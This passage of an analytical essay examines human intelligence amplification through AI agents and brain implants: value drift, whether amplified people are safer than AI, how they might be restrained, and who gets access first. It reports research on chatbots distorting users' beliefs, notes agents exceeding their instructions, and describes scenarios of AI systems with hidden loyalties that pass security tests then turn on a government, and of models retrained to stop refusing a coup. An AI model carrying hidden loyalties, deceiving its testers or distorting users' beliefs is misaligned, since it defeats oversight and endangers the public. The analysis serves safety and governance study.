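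Anthropic and the University of Toronto published a broader measure in January 2026. They had an AI classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It rated about one in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and about one in 2,100 as having severe potential to distort the user's value judgements. These conversations could have misled someone but may not have done so. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more favourably than others.

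None of this shows how many people a chatbot has made psychotic. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees and see who falls ill. The rates per conversation are also a poor guide to the risk for someone who talks to machines for ten hours a day. If one conversation in 1,300 is risky, and the risk is the same for everybody, a person who has 50 conversations a day would have a risky one about every 26 days.

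The engineer's work gives her some protection, because her programs either pass their tests or fail, and this keeps g low for her beliefs about code. She has no comparable test for her beliefs about her own importance or about whether her colleagues' objections deserve an answer.

### Corruption or growth?

A person can change for the worse without believing anything false. Value drift is a gradual change in what a person wants that they would have rejected if they had foreseen it. This definition is hard to apply because people's values change all the time and they are usually glad of it; most adults, for example, don't want to be governed by what they wanted at 15.

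The later person's approval proves very little, because somebody who lost all empathy wouldn't miss it. But the earlier person's judgment can't be final either, or a bigot who became tolerant would count as corrupted. How the change came about seems a more useful test. If the engineer stops consulting her colleagues because she has compared their advice with the results, her earlier self could follow that reasoning and dispute it. Her earlier self would have no such reasoning to examine if she stopped because her agents always agreed with her and people had started to feel tiresome.

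Patients who receive brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder face a version of this problem. In *Becoming more oneself?*, patients described large changes, but they had generally regained interest in things they used to like, and some said they held the same opinions as before but now dared to express them. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that a change considered a side effect in someone with a movement disorder may be part of recovery in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. So we can't call a change corruption just because it is large or because a machine caused it.

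In discussing immortality, Vinge argued that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To live on, it would have to grow, and once it had grown enough, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" A person might lose that fellow-feeling even if every step was an improvement by their own standards.

Growing up is a partial answer to Vinge, because most adults still feel some tenderness for the children they were. But adults live among children and other adults, who remind them what it's like to be small or slow. A person who had become far more intelligent than everyone else might have no such reminders. If she no longer cared about the mind she used to have, it's hard to see why she would care about the rest of us, who would still have minds like that.

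### Switching off and asking

Being able to reverse an amplification seems the natural safeguard. Doctors in the Netherlands used reversibility this way with a man whose stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He needed to be in a psychiatric hospital when it was on, and was of sound mind but bedridden when it was off. The doctors switched it off and asked him which he wanted, and he chose to have it on, knowing what it would do to him. They could respect that choice because he made it while the stimulator wasn't affecting his mind.

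An amplified person could arrange something similar by agreeing beforehand to spend regular periods without the machines and to decide important questions about further amplification during them. This works only if switching off restores the earlier person. A stimulator's effects on mood often fade once the current stops, but new beliefs, habits and friendships don't disappear when a computer is turned off. Leggett's case also shows that going back can injure the person. The arrangement also needs the changed person's cooperation, so the agreement should be made before amplification, and someone else should be able to enforce it.

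Outside checks matter because people are poor judges of how they themselves have changed. *Losing Meaning* reports that some patients with stimulators insist they haven't changed, while their families and carers say they have. The families may be wrong, or may simply have preferred how the patient behaved before. Still, their disagreement is a reason to look more closely, and a person working alone with forty agents may have nobody in a position to disagree.

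The comparison should also include the engineer's views from before she started. Suppose she writes down her answers to a hundred hard moral and practical questions at that point, and then loses 1 per cent of her remaining agreement with them every month. No monthly comparison would look alarming, but after ten years she would agree with only about 30 per cent of what she first wrote (0.99¹²⁰). Some of the change might reflect greater wisdom. She would have to explain it to people who knew her at the start, and they would need to allow for how persuasive she had become.

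## Would an amplified human be safer than an AI, and could others restrain one?

The engineer's old friends may conclude that she has changed for the worse, but that helps little unless somebody can stop her. Restraint would matter less if amplified humans tended to be safer than AI systems of similar ability. Writers disagree about whether they would be safer or more dangerous.

### Starting from a decent person

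Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on controlling a mind far more capable than ours. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to the chapter, lists his four ways of giving such a mind acceptable motives. Its designers could specify the right goals directly. They could limit its goals so that it doesn't want to interfere with most of the world. They could give it a procedure for working out what people value. Or they could start with a creature that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, which Bostrom calls augmentation.

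Augmentation is attractive because writing human values down is so hard. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher imagines a robot with orders never to let a human come to harm. It might put everyone into an artificial coma, since people who are awake keep getting hurt. We could add an exception for comas, but we would probably have forgotten something else. A decent person doesn't need the exception. The argument for augmentation, spelled out, is:

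1. A mind far above human level is dangerous if its motives are bad.
2. Nobody knows how to design good motives reliably.
3. Some people already have motives that are good enough.
4. Those motives survive when the person becomes far more intelligent.
5. So a mind that starts as one of these people is safer than one that people design.

Danaher doubts the fourth premise because repeated upgrades could exaggerate any bias the person started with, and even a kind person's values might drift. The third premise is true but hard to act on. He writes that it might be wonderful to augment a Florence Nightingale but a nightmare to augment a Hitler, so someone would have to pick the right people and turn the others away. Bostrom thought we would rarely get to choose augmentation for its safety, since it is an option only if the technology for enhancing minds arrives before AI does.

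His example is a human brain copied into a computer, where the motives and the extra intelligence belong to the same mind. In a coupled system, the good motives belong to the engineer, but her agents do most of the work, and their aims come from their training. Her motives therefore make the system safe only to the extent that she controls it.

One reader in the *Superintelligence 14* discussion thought an AI with years of testing behind it would be safer to augment than a person. The reader argued that engineers could trace the AI's values, whereas brain injuries show how drastically a person's character can change. Tracing values has proved hard in today's language models, but the point about testing is a good one. A developer can put an AI through a million invented temptations, erase it and start again, which would be unethical to do to a person.

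### Birds and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky (2008) compared human enhancement with AI in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* and preferred AI. He first asked whether enhancement could come before AI, and then whether that would be desirable, so that nobody would get attached to an option that didn't exist.

Yudkowsky's test case was scanning a person's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrading it. The computer would have to imitate every biological detail that affects thought, which takes far more computing power than the brain has. To upgrade the result, researchers would also need to know what each part contributes to intelligence. Anyone who had all this could probably have built an AI already. He compared the problem to building aircraft, where he expected it to be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird. He also thought a milder enhancement, such as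 raising an average person's IQ to 140, would give humanity nothing new, because people with that IQ already exist.

He thought augmented humans and AIs each had safety advantages. A kind human already has the moral understanding that a programmer would struggle to specify. But evolution didn't give the brain safety margins for large changes, whereas engineers could design an AI to keep its goals while it improved itself. He also suggested that an evil augmented human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He held these views tentatively and said he might change jobs if somebody found a safe and powerful way to augment people.

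Yudkowsky has since become much keener on augmentation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that Yudkowsky now proposes it as a main way, or even the main way, to keep AI from killing everyone. People would first have to delay the most dangerous AI somehow, and the amplified humans would then work out how to make it safe.

The two positions can be reconciled. In 2008 the case for AI depended on designers being able to choose its motives. If they can't do that yet, people who might learn how become very valuable, and a delay in AI development would give them time to grow up and start work. But the plan would work poorly if people were amplified by coupling them to AI agents. Agents have helped most with jobs like the Bun translation, where people can immediately test whether the work is right, and nobody has such tests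 for whether a superhuman AI is safe. Better agents would also require some of the progress that the delay is supposed to prevent.

### More intelligence for everyone

Benson-Tilsen also offers a "three-line proof" that amplification makes us safer, though he admits it isn't really a proof. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI. It would be an odd coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest one, he argues, so more intelligence should probably help.

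That "no" is less obvious than he suggests. A much less intelligent species couldn't build a dangerous AI. People may now be clever enough to build one but not to control it, in which case a little more intelligence could make things worse before a lot more made them better.

Benson-Tilsen's other reasons are more persuasive. He thinks big successes generally need more ideas than big disasters do, especially when there is only one attempt, so extra intelligence should do more to bring about successes than disasters. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, for example, but helping the patient takes a great deal of knowledge. Smarter AI researchers would also find it easier to see where their own work was heading. And if millions of enhanced people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on an AI to do it.

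These benefits depend on enhancing many people. Benson-Tilsen warns that if only a few have a powerful technology, immoral people may capture it, or having it may lead the few to behave badly. If everyone has it, the decent majority also gets better at policing the rest. His argument for amplifying humanity therefore comes close to opposing the amplification of a single person.

He mainly has genetics in mind, and expects parents to use it for their future children. One of his reasons, that enhanced people would make AI less necessary, clearly fails for coupling with AI, because the engineer's forty agents are AI and the money she pays for them helps fund better ones. A brain-computer interface needn't connect to an AI. One participant in the discussion of *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* suggested interfaces as a backup plan in case work on safe AI went slowly and other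 threats loomed. But such a plan would need interfaces that improve a healthy person's judgement, and present ones do almost nothing for it.

### A rather sinister elite

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer approach, since people would take part in it themselves. On reflection, he was sure only that it might give us more options. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have taught us to treat competition as deadly. He added that much of this may be unnecessary today, because losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their businesses. But an amplified human would still have the old instincts, and a mind built from scratch might be much kinder.

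That hope looks weaker now because language models learn from text full of rivalry and revenge, so their developers don't start from nothing either.

Michael Anissimov, a futurist who helped to organise the Singularity Summit conferences, took Vinge's side more firmly in an interview with Gizmodo (2016). He said that amplified humans would be far less predictable and controllable than AI could be. They might have vast intellects but ordinary morals, and use their intelligence for selfish or even genocidal ends. Someone cleverer than everybody else might also feel so alienated that they lost all empathy. He coined "Maximillian" for a leader who uses enhancement to make himself unassailable. He argued that a properly programmed AI would have benevolence as its entire core, with no hidden self that could rebel.

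Anissimov compares a realistic human with an ideal AI, but developers don't program motives into today's systems line by line, and some agents have already gone beyond their instructions. A fairer comparison would be between an ambitious person and an AI trained as well as developers currently can.

An amplified human has some safety advantages over an AI. Other people roughly understand what she wants and what might tempt or frighten her. She sleeps, she has one body, and she can't make a thousand copies of herself. Police, courts and employers already know how to deal with someone like that. This probably makes her safer than an AI of the same ability while she is only somewhat more capable than other people. The advantage shrinks as she gets further ahead, because they understand her less well and her agents can act in many places while she sleeps.

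### One attacker is enough

Persson and Savulescu (2008), in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, worried more about murderers than about a ruling elite. Science keeps making biological and other weapons easier to build. Drugs, implants or genetic changes that improved thinking could speed this up, and a few people are capable of terrible things. They concluded that it is urgent to improve people's morals, perhaps by biological means, and that if this is still a long way off, we have a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement.

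Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. If a hundred people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 0.01 per cent. If a million people have the means, it is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). This is awkward for Benson-Tilsen, because giving everyone the same power makes it harder for one person to dominate the rest but also makes it more likely that someone will do enormous damage.

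The philosopher John Harris objected that holding back enhancement would also delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend this objection, arguing that the proposal would delay moral enhancement too. Fenton (2010) had made a similar point in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Nobody yet knows how to make people more altruistic or just with a drug, and finding out would take a lot of research, which cleverer scientists could do sooner.

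*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* questions whether the two are separate. It argues that anyone trying to make a person think better must partly aim at certain moral goods, because thinking well requires them. That may be true of education, but it seems much less true of coupling a person to computers, because the engineer can rent another forty agents without becoming more honest or fair.

The danger Persson and Savulescu describe also applies to coupled systems, and may be greater there, since someone can rent an agent in minutes without a prescription. But the company that runs an agent can see a request for help with a pathogen and refuse it, whereas a drug's maker never learns what its customers are thinking about.

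### More capable but no wiser

After arguing for amplification, Benson-Tilsen wrote a second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, listing every way he could think of that amplification might make AI more dangerous. He doesn't believe all of them, but he says some give him real pause.

In the part of the list about research, he distinguishes big, expensive training projects from blue-sky work, which researchers can do with ordinary computers and good ideas. Regulators can find a large data centre, but they can't easily detect researchers discussing ideas. Blue-sky work also depends most on difficult ideas, so cleverer people would speed it up most. Extra intelligence does much less to speed up convincing ministers and the public of a danger, because that takes patience and legwork.

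The first people to use a risky enhancement may be those who care least about warnings. They might form a close group who share blind spots and stop correcting one another. Society would have little experience with amplified people, and would find it harder to teach them its values, notice when they were lying or mistaken, and punish them when they did wrong. Benson-Tilsen compares gaining ability without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

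One reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and pointed out that almost none of them work on the danger from AI. A commenter called the figure too high, and the reader's later estimates ranged from one million to 7.5 million. Even if there are only a million, the fact that so few work on the danger would show that intelligence doesn't reliably lead people to work on what matters most. The discussion didn't settle how strategically competent enhanced people would be. One commenter guessed that the answer would still favour amplification, along with work on other traits, for example through good parenting.

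Most of this second list applies to coupling at least as well as to genetic enhancement. Enhanced children would have parents and teachers for 18 years, and society would have that long to prepare. An adult who starts using a thousand agents can become far more capable in a week, with whatever character she already has.

### Why one person can't usually seize a country

A powerful person today needs other people. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow had the heads of the army and the KGB on their side. But members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

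Each additional helper also makes a plot harder to keep secret. Suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. With ten people, the chance that nobody does is 90 per cent. With a hundred it is 37 per cent, and with a thousand it is about one in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). People don't actually decide independently, and many will go along with a coup once it looks likely to succeed, but it can't look likely to succeed until enough of them have already gone along.

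*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy, and in the extreme case let one person seize power alone. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The leader of an AI company could build secret loyalty to himself into systems that others buy, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

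Today's agents can write code and letters, but they can't guard a bridge or arrest a minister. For now, that's a strong reason to doubt that anyone could do without human soldiers. But a plotter would need machines only for the jobs that people would refuse to do. In Moscow, a few hundred reliable machines might have been enough.

The machines might also refuse to take part, since developers train their models to turn down requests for help with serious crimes. An agent that reported a coup would be a better safeguard than a clerk who was too frightened to. But copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, unlike clerks, who each decide for themselves. The plotter can also test a copy privately beforehand and retrain it if it refuses. So AI labour could make a coup much harder or much easier, depending largely on who controls the training.

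Another objection is that the government and everyone else will have AI too. Davidson and his colleagues think this won't happen unless people arrange it. They want AI companies to share their best systems with several parties, set rules against misuse and check for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. These measures seem sensible however likely a coup is.

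The need for other people is also the biggest difference between biological enhancement and coupling. Someone with the best brain in history would still have to persuade soldiers to follow her, though she might be very good at it. A ruler with a million obedient agents wouldn't have to persuade anybody or be especially clever. By the removal test, such a ruler might contribute nothing except being the person the agents obey.

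### Law, rivals and suppliers

An amplified individual has a body, which gives the law a great advantage over her. Police can find her, and a judge can jail her without access to her machines. Agents she had already started might keep running, but nobody would give them new orders. If an AI had spread to a thousand computers, the police would have nobody to arrest.

First, however, somebody has to notice what she is doing and prove it. Courts take months, whereas Sumner's agents rewrote half a million lines of code in 11 days. Benson-Tilsen suggests that enforcement can fail quite suddenly, citing tax evasion and pirated media. A regulator who can investigate 100 cases a year can keep up with 90 new ones, but falls further behind every year if there are 110. Regulators could use agents too, but there are good reasons to require a human to review the evidence, and that would limit how much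 faster they could work. The law also does little to restrain someone the police already obey.

Rivals can act faster than courts. If other people have agents as good as hers, they can find security flaws in her software, outbid her, expose her or warn her targets. The shorter her lead, the better this works. It fails if the rivals join her, or if they neglect safety to keep up. They also can't do much about a person who wants only to destroy, since catching up with her after an attack doesn't undo the damage.

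Suppliers are the strongest restraint on the engineer herself. Sumner's 64 agents cost about $15,000 a day at public prices, or roughly $230 each. Ten thousand agents at that rate would cost $2.3 million a day, and a supplier would surely want to know what they were for. It could read the requests, refuse some of them or close the account in a minute. This restraint works only on coupled systems, because a genetically enhanced brain doesn't depend on a supplier to keep working.

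She could escape a supplier's control by running a freely available model on her own computers. The model and hardware she could get might still be enough for a crime, but she would be behind anyone with better ones. A supplier could also misuse its power by cutting off a critic or a competitor. And it can't restrain its own leaders, because the head of a company that makes the agents, or a government that takes the company over, has no account that someone else could close. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about these people, who have to be restrained from inside the organisation or by other companies and states.

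### Implants for the subjects

A ruler who had replaced most officials with machines would still depend on a few people, and brain-computer interfaces might let him control them too. Rafferty (2021) argues in the *Journal of Futures Studies* that such interfaces could make totalitarian rule permanent. In this scenario, the ruler gains power through other people's implants and doesn't need one himself.

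Rafferty argues that an interface that reads the brain could reveal how people feel about the ruler, including officials who have hidden their doubts. Researchers have already used brain signals to tell positive emotions from negative ones, and to detect that someone has seen a face before even when the person doesn't consciously remember it. An interface that writes to the brain could punish disloyal thoughts with pain, or produce affection for the ruler and suppress anger. In Rafferty's scenario, rebellions and palace coups would be nearly impossible, and nuclear weapons would keep out foreign armies.

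He goes on to argue that this would gradually change the whole world. Free countries sometimes become dictatorships, and dictatorships sometimes become free. If a fraction f of free countries falls each year and a fraction r of dictatorships recovers, the share of free countries settles at

r / (r + f)

With f at 0.5 per cent and r at 1 per cent, two thirds of countries are free in the long run. If interfaces cut r to 0.1 per cent, only a sixth are. If they cut it to zero, as Rafferty fears, every free country eventually falls and never recovers. With f still at 0.5 per cent, though, more than a third of the countries free at the start would still be free after 200 years.

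The technology is nowhere near this. The typing and cursor implants need a willing user to train the decoder, and a prisoner could refuse or think about something else. Recognising a face is also much simpler than holding a political opinion, and nobody has shown that an implant can install loyalty. Rafferty points out that stimulation could still inflict pain, which is cruder but would work on people who don't cooperate. However, dictators have always been able to inflict pain, and some have still lost power.

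He also assumes that nearly everyone would have an implant, perhaps because companies had sold them widely before the regime took over. That would take decades if it happened at all. But a ruler with AI soldiers and AI clerks would need implants only in the generals, engineers and guards who could still betray him, which might mean fifty operations instead of fifty million.

Rafferty considers a ban on non-medical implants, modelled on the landmine treaty, and safer designs that only read the brain from outside the skull. He doubts that laws would survive a crisis, and he thinks it would be hard to keep the technology from dictators, since it needs no rare material like enriched uranium. He also suggests that attackers could free people by disabling their implants with an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack. A pulse would also disable implants that patients depend on and much of the equipment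 in nearby hospitals.

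## Who gets amplification first, and what happens to everyone else?

Most of the people who have received brain-computer interfaces so far were unable to use their hands or to speak, and they took a surgical risk for an early device. By contrast, new AI models usually go first to people who already have an advantage, starting with the staff of the company that built the model, then selected organisations, then anyone who can pay.

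### Patients go first

Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist who had pioneered implants for paralysed people, is a rare exception. In 2014 he had a surgeon in Belize put electrodes into his own healthy brain so he could study speech. He couldn't speak for a while after the operation, and surgeons later had to remove some of the equipment.

Everyone else on record is a patient. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, by Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, counted 67 participants in trials by 21 research groups between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink has since become the largest single programme and now reports more than 30 participants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Seven of them had surgery at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients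 now participating in Neuralink trial*. This pace is quick for brain surgery but far slower than Musk expected. In July 2024 he predicted about a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial of its experimental implant, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Other American companies are further behind. In June 2026 Paradromics operated on its first trial participant, a 68-year-old woman who can now talk to her grandchildren on the phone (Entrepreneur, *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant Turned Her Thoughts Into*). It plans to enrol ten people. Ten people received the first version of Synchron's implant, which surgeons pass through a vein. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó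 las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), citing Wired, says the company has paused its trial of the second version because of a poorly performing cable. Synchron says it found no safety problem.

China was the first country to approve an implanted interface for sale. Its regulator approved NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, on 13 March 2026. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain instead of entering the tissue. When a patient tries to close a hand, the system detects the attempt and inflates a glove that closes the hand. Thirty-six people had received NEO in trials before it was approved, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted the first commercial one on 13 July.

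These figures add up to about 145 people. The true number is probably higher because other groups have operated since 2023, but some people may have been counted twice. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) warns that published patient groups sometimes overlap and that researchers have followed too few patients for long enough. Tu concludes that doctors shouldn't treat any type of implant as generally safe. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty in order to use a computer again, but it's much harder to justify for a healthy person who can already use one.

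Going first also has a drawback for the patient. Vance points out in *The Merge* that Noland Arbaugh, as Neuralink's first participant, would by definition get the worst implant the company would ever make. Arbaugh knew this and wanted to help later patients. People who wait will get a better device, while a programmer who waits for a new AI model only loses time.

### What does an implant cost?

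Zhang's *40万元临床应用* (2026) reports that NEO costs about 400,000 yuan (roughly $57,000) and that a patient in Shanghai still pays more than 300,000 yuan after insurance. Huxiu's *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股* (2026) says that Huhuibao, a supplementary insurance scheme in Shanghai, covers up to 150,000 yuan of the materials, which could reduce the patient's share to 250,000 yuan. But Huxiu's *全球首例！中国脑机接口落地* (2026) says that the payment rules, and even the charges themselves, were still unclear in July.

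Money alone isn't enough to get the device. The approval covers only working-age adults in stable condition whose neck injuries have left them unable to grasp. They also have to train six hours a day for more than a month. About 3.7 million people in China live with a spinal cord injury, but far fewer would qualify, and each patient who does needs a surgeon and a rehabilitation team.

People who do qualify can benefit greatly. Three months after surgery, all 32 participants in the main trial could grasp with the system's help. In 22 of them, the hand had also improved without the glove, by at least six points on a standard 57-point test. A healthy buyer would gain nothing from a glove that closes the hand, so NEO's price is not the price of becoming superhuman.

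### Governments and armies

Public money may change who gets implants later. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that the government has named the technology a "future industry" and included it in the Five-Year Plan for 2026–30. *脑机接口首张处方在上海开出* (Jin, 2026) describes Shanghai's own plan, which aims for high-quality control of devices by the brain by 2027 and high-quality control of the brain by devices by 2030. The city's agencies worked closely together on NEO, which reached its first patient only four months after approval.

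South Korea is planning a programme called K-Moonshot, according to an essay by the biomedical engineer Lim Chang-hwan in Hankyung (2026). Lim stresses that interfaces are restoring lost abilities before extending normal ones. National programmes have mostly started with patients too, though the companies and skills they fund could later serve healthy users.

Armies are the most likely exception. Erler and Müller cite reports that the American and Chinese militaries have considered interfaces for silent communication between soldiers and for faster decisions by commanders. Other proposals include steering swarms of drones by thought and using stimulation to dull pain or fear. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded six teams to develop non-surgical interfaces for able-bodied service members. The choice to avoid surgery suggests that even an army saw it as a serious obstacle.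 None of this shows that an interface has given any soldier an advantage, although a working military programme might well stay secret.

### The queue for AI

Staff at AI developers can use a model as soon as it is useful, often for free. One such employee, Jarred Sumner, translated Bun in May 2026 with a version of Claude that outsiders couldn't buy.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave it to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix their flaws before attackers had equally good tools.

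OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September 2026, but in a similar order. A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and programmers would follow within days. The public version has most of the model's abilities but refuses advanced requests about hacking. Only a small group of testers gets the full abilities, and ordinary subscribers may wait indefinitely for them.

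There is a good case for giving defenders access first. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. If both get it on the same day, the thief needs to find only one flaw, while the bank has to repair them all. Giving the bank a head start protects its customers too. But the developer has to decide who counts as a defender, and it will naturally think first of large organisations it already knows. A small company that supplies software to hospitals might need the model just as badly and never hear about the programme.

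### How long does a lead last?

For most abilities, the lead ends no later than when somebody publishes an equally good open model, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models matched the best closed models' scores on its capabilities index about three months later, on average. An earlier Epoch report, *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), found lags of five to 22 months, depending on the test.

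The real lead is probably longer than three months. Epoch counts from a closed model's release, so if staff have already used it for two months, they are five months ahead of people who rely on open models. Developers may also tune open models to do well on well-known tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is on unfamiliar work. Most people can't run the best open models at home. In 2025 Epoch estimated that models that fit on one expensive gaming graphics card were about six to twelve months behind the frontier.

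Price matters as much as permission. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had fallen by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch wasn't sure they would last. If the price of translating a program like Bun falls only tenfold a year, the $165,000 job will cost $16,500 after one year and $1,650 after two. A company could then pay the price of a laptop for work that only an employee of a wealthy laboratory could do in 2026.

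The best results are getting more expensive, because people now pay for models to think longer and run many copies at once. In 2023 the best version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI was also selling a $200 plan. The OpenAI researchers who use agents most heavily run up more than $7,000 in usage a day. That is about $154,000 in a month of 22 working days, or 770 times the price of the $200 plan. They don't pay for this themselves, and almost nobody outside such a company could afford to.

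Whether the lag does harm therefore depends on the task. Someone who wants to translate a program, write a contract or learn chemistry only needs a model that is good enough, and once that model is cheap, they lose nothing if the leader has a newer one. A trader or litigator needs a model as good as the opponent's and stays behind, because the opponent has a newer model by the time they catch up.

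### Who gains when everyone has the same tool?

When Kasparov and Topalov could both consult a computer, Kasparov's usual advantage disappeared. Several large studies have found the same levelling effect in work tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster, graders rated their work about 18 per cent higher, and the gap between weak and strong writers shrank.

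*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. It compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant increased the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 14 per cent on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while the most skilled hardly improved at all.

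In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43 per cent, and the others improved by 17 per cent. But on a task chosen because the model got it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

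*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no clear difference to their results. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those who were doing badly got about 8 per cent worse. Everyone with the mentor could get the same advice, but the weaker owners seem to have asked about harder problems, and owners have to know which suggestions suit their business.

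The evidence from programming is mixed. Three randomised trials with 4,867 developers, which Cui and colleagues describe in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, found that a tool for completing code raised output by about 26 per cent, with larger gains for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, instead looked at code that people had published on GitHub. Beginners used AI for more of their code, but only experienced programmers became measurably more productive. That second study is observational, so the two kinds of programmer may have differed in other ways. (A widely quoted 2024 paper claimed that AI helped the best materials scientists most, but MIT later said it had no confidence in the data.)

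These results seem to depend on whether the tool supplies the answer or leaves the person to judge it. Suppose a novice would score 40 on a task and an expert 80, and an AI can write an answer worth 75. If each person submits the better of their own answer and the AI's, the novice gets 75 and the expert 80, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 5. The support agents were close to this case because their assistant had learned from the chats of the company's best agents.

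Suppose two researchers each have time for two projects a year. Half of the first researcher's projects are good, compared with a tenth of the second's, so they average 1 and 0.2 good projects a year. With agents, each can run 20 projects, and they average 10 and 2. The first researcher is still five times as productive, but the gap between them has grown from 0.8 good projects a year to 8. If good projects also attract money for more agents, the gap will grow further.

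The engineer with forty agents is closer to the second case, because her main job is choosing the work and catching the faults. Most studies that found levelling tested chatbots or assistants on short tasks with clear goals. They are good evidence about that kind of work, but they don't show that giving everyone forty agents would make people more equal. If agents get better at judging the work, though, her advantage over a novice could shrink.

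### Does her gain cost anyone else?

Some goods, which economists call positional goods, help people only by ranking them above others. Height is a common example. A tall person may see better at a concert, but if everyone in the audience grows by ten centimetres, nobody sees better. Other goods, such as good health or a cure for a disease, are valuable however many people have them.

Greater intelligence can give a person an advantage over others, and it can also benefit other people. If 100 lawyers compete for ten partnerships and one of them becomes far cleverer, she will probably get a partnership that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If all 100 improve equally, there are still only ten partnerships, and each lawyer has paid for the improvement. But their clients may get better advice, and a researcher who uses the same improvement to find a new antibiotic helps people she has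 never met.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, rely on this second kind of benefit. They argue that cleverer people benefit others through inventions, better decisions and higher productivity, so society may have good reason to subsidise enhancement, as it does education. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan counts literacy, numeracy and science as enhancements that people already have. They began with a few people, and many became more useful as they spread, since writing is of little use if nobody else can read. He also expects governments to spread productive enhancements, for the same reason they pay for schools.

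Buchanan doesn't assume this will happen fast enough by itself. He has proposed an international institution to help useful innovations reach poor people sooner, with prizes for inventors and, in some cases, licences that override a patent. He is right to want something like it, because literacy took centuries to reach most people, and those who had it sometimes kept it from others. Several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, because slaveholders understood that literacy would help the people they enslaved resist.

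AI fits the optimistic view better than implants do. Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots within a few years of their appearance, many for free. Implants can't spread nearly that fast, because each one requires brain surgery. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) includes inequality among the problems that implants for healthy people would raise.

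The best reply to Buchanan is that even a short lead may be long enough to gain lasting power. A person who finds security flaws a month before anyone else can break into thousands of systems and leave hidden ways back in that remain after the flaws are repaired. Someone with better forecasts for a year can buy land or companies and keep them after everyone else has the same forecasts. As in the growth model, the advantage lasts because the leader has used the lead to get something rivals can't copy. A coup carried out with AI would do the same on a much larger scale. Literacy is a poor guide here because no early reader could have used reading to take control of a country within a month.

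The order of access matters most for abilities that help people seize things or shut others out. An engineer who learns to translate programs a year before her competitors will earn more for a while, and the programs will still be useful afterwards. The case for restricting her is much weaker than the case for restricting somebody who can break into any computer.

### Can anyone afford to refuse?

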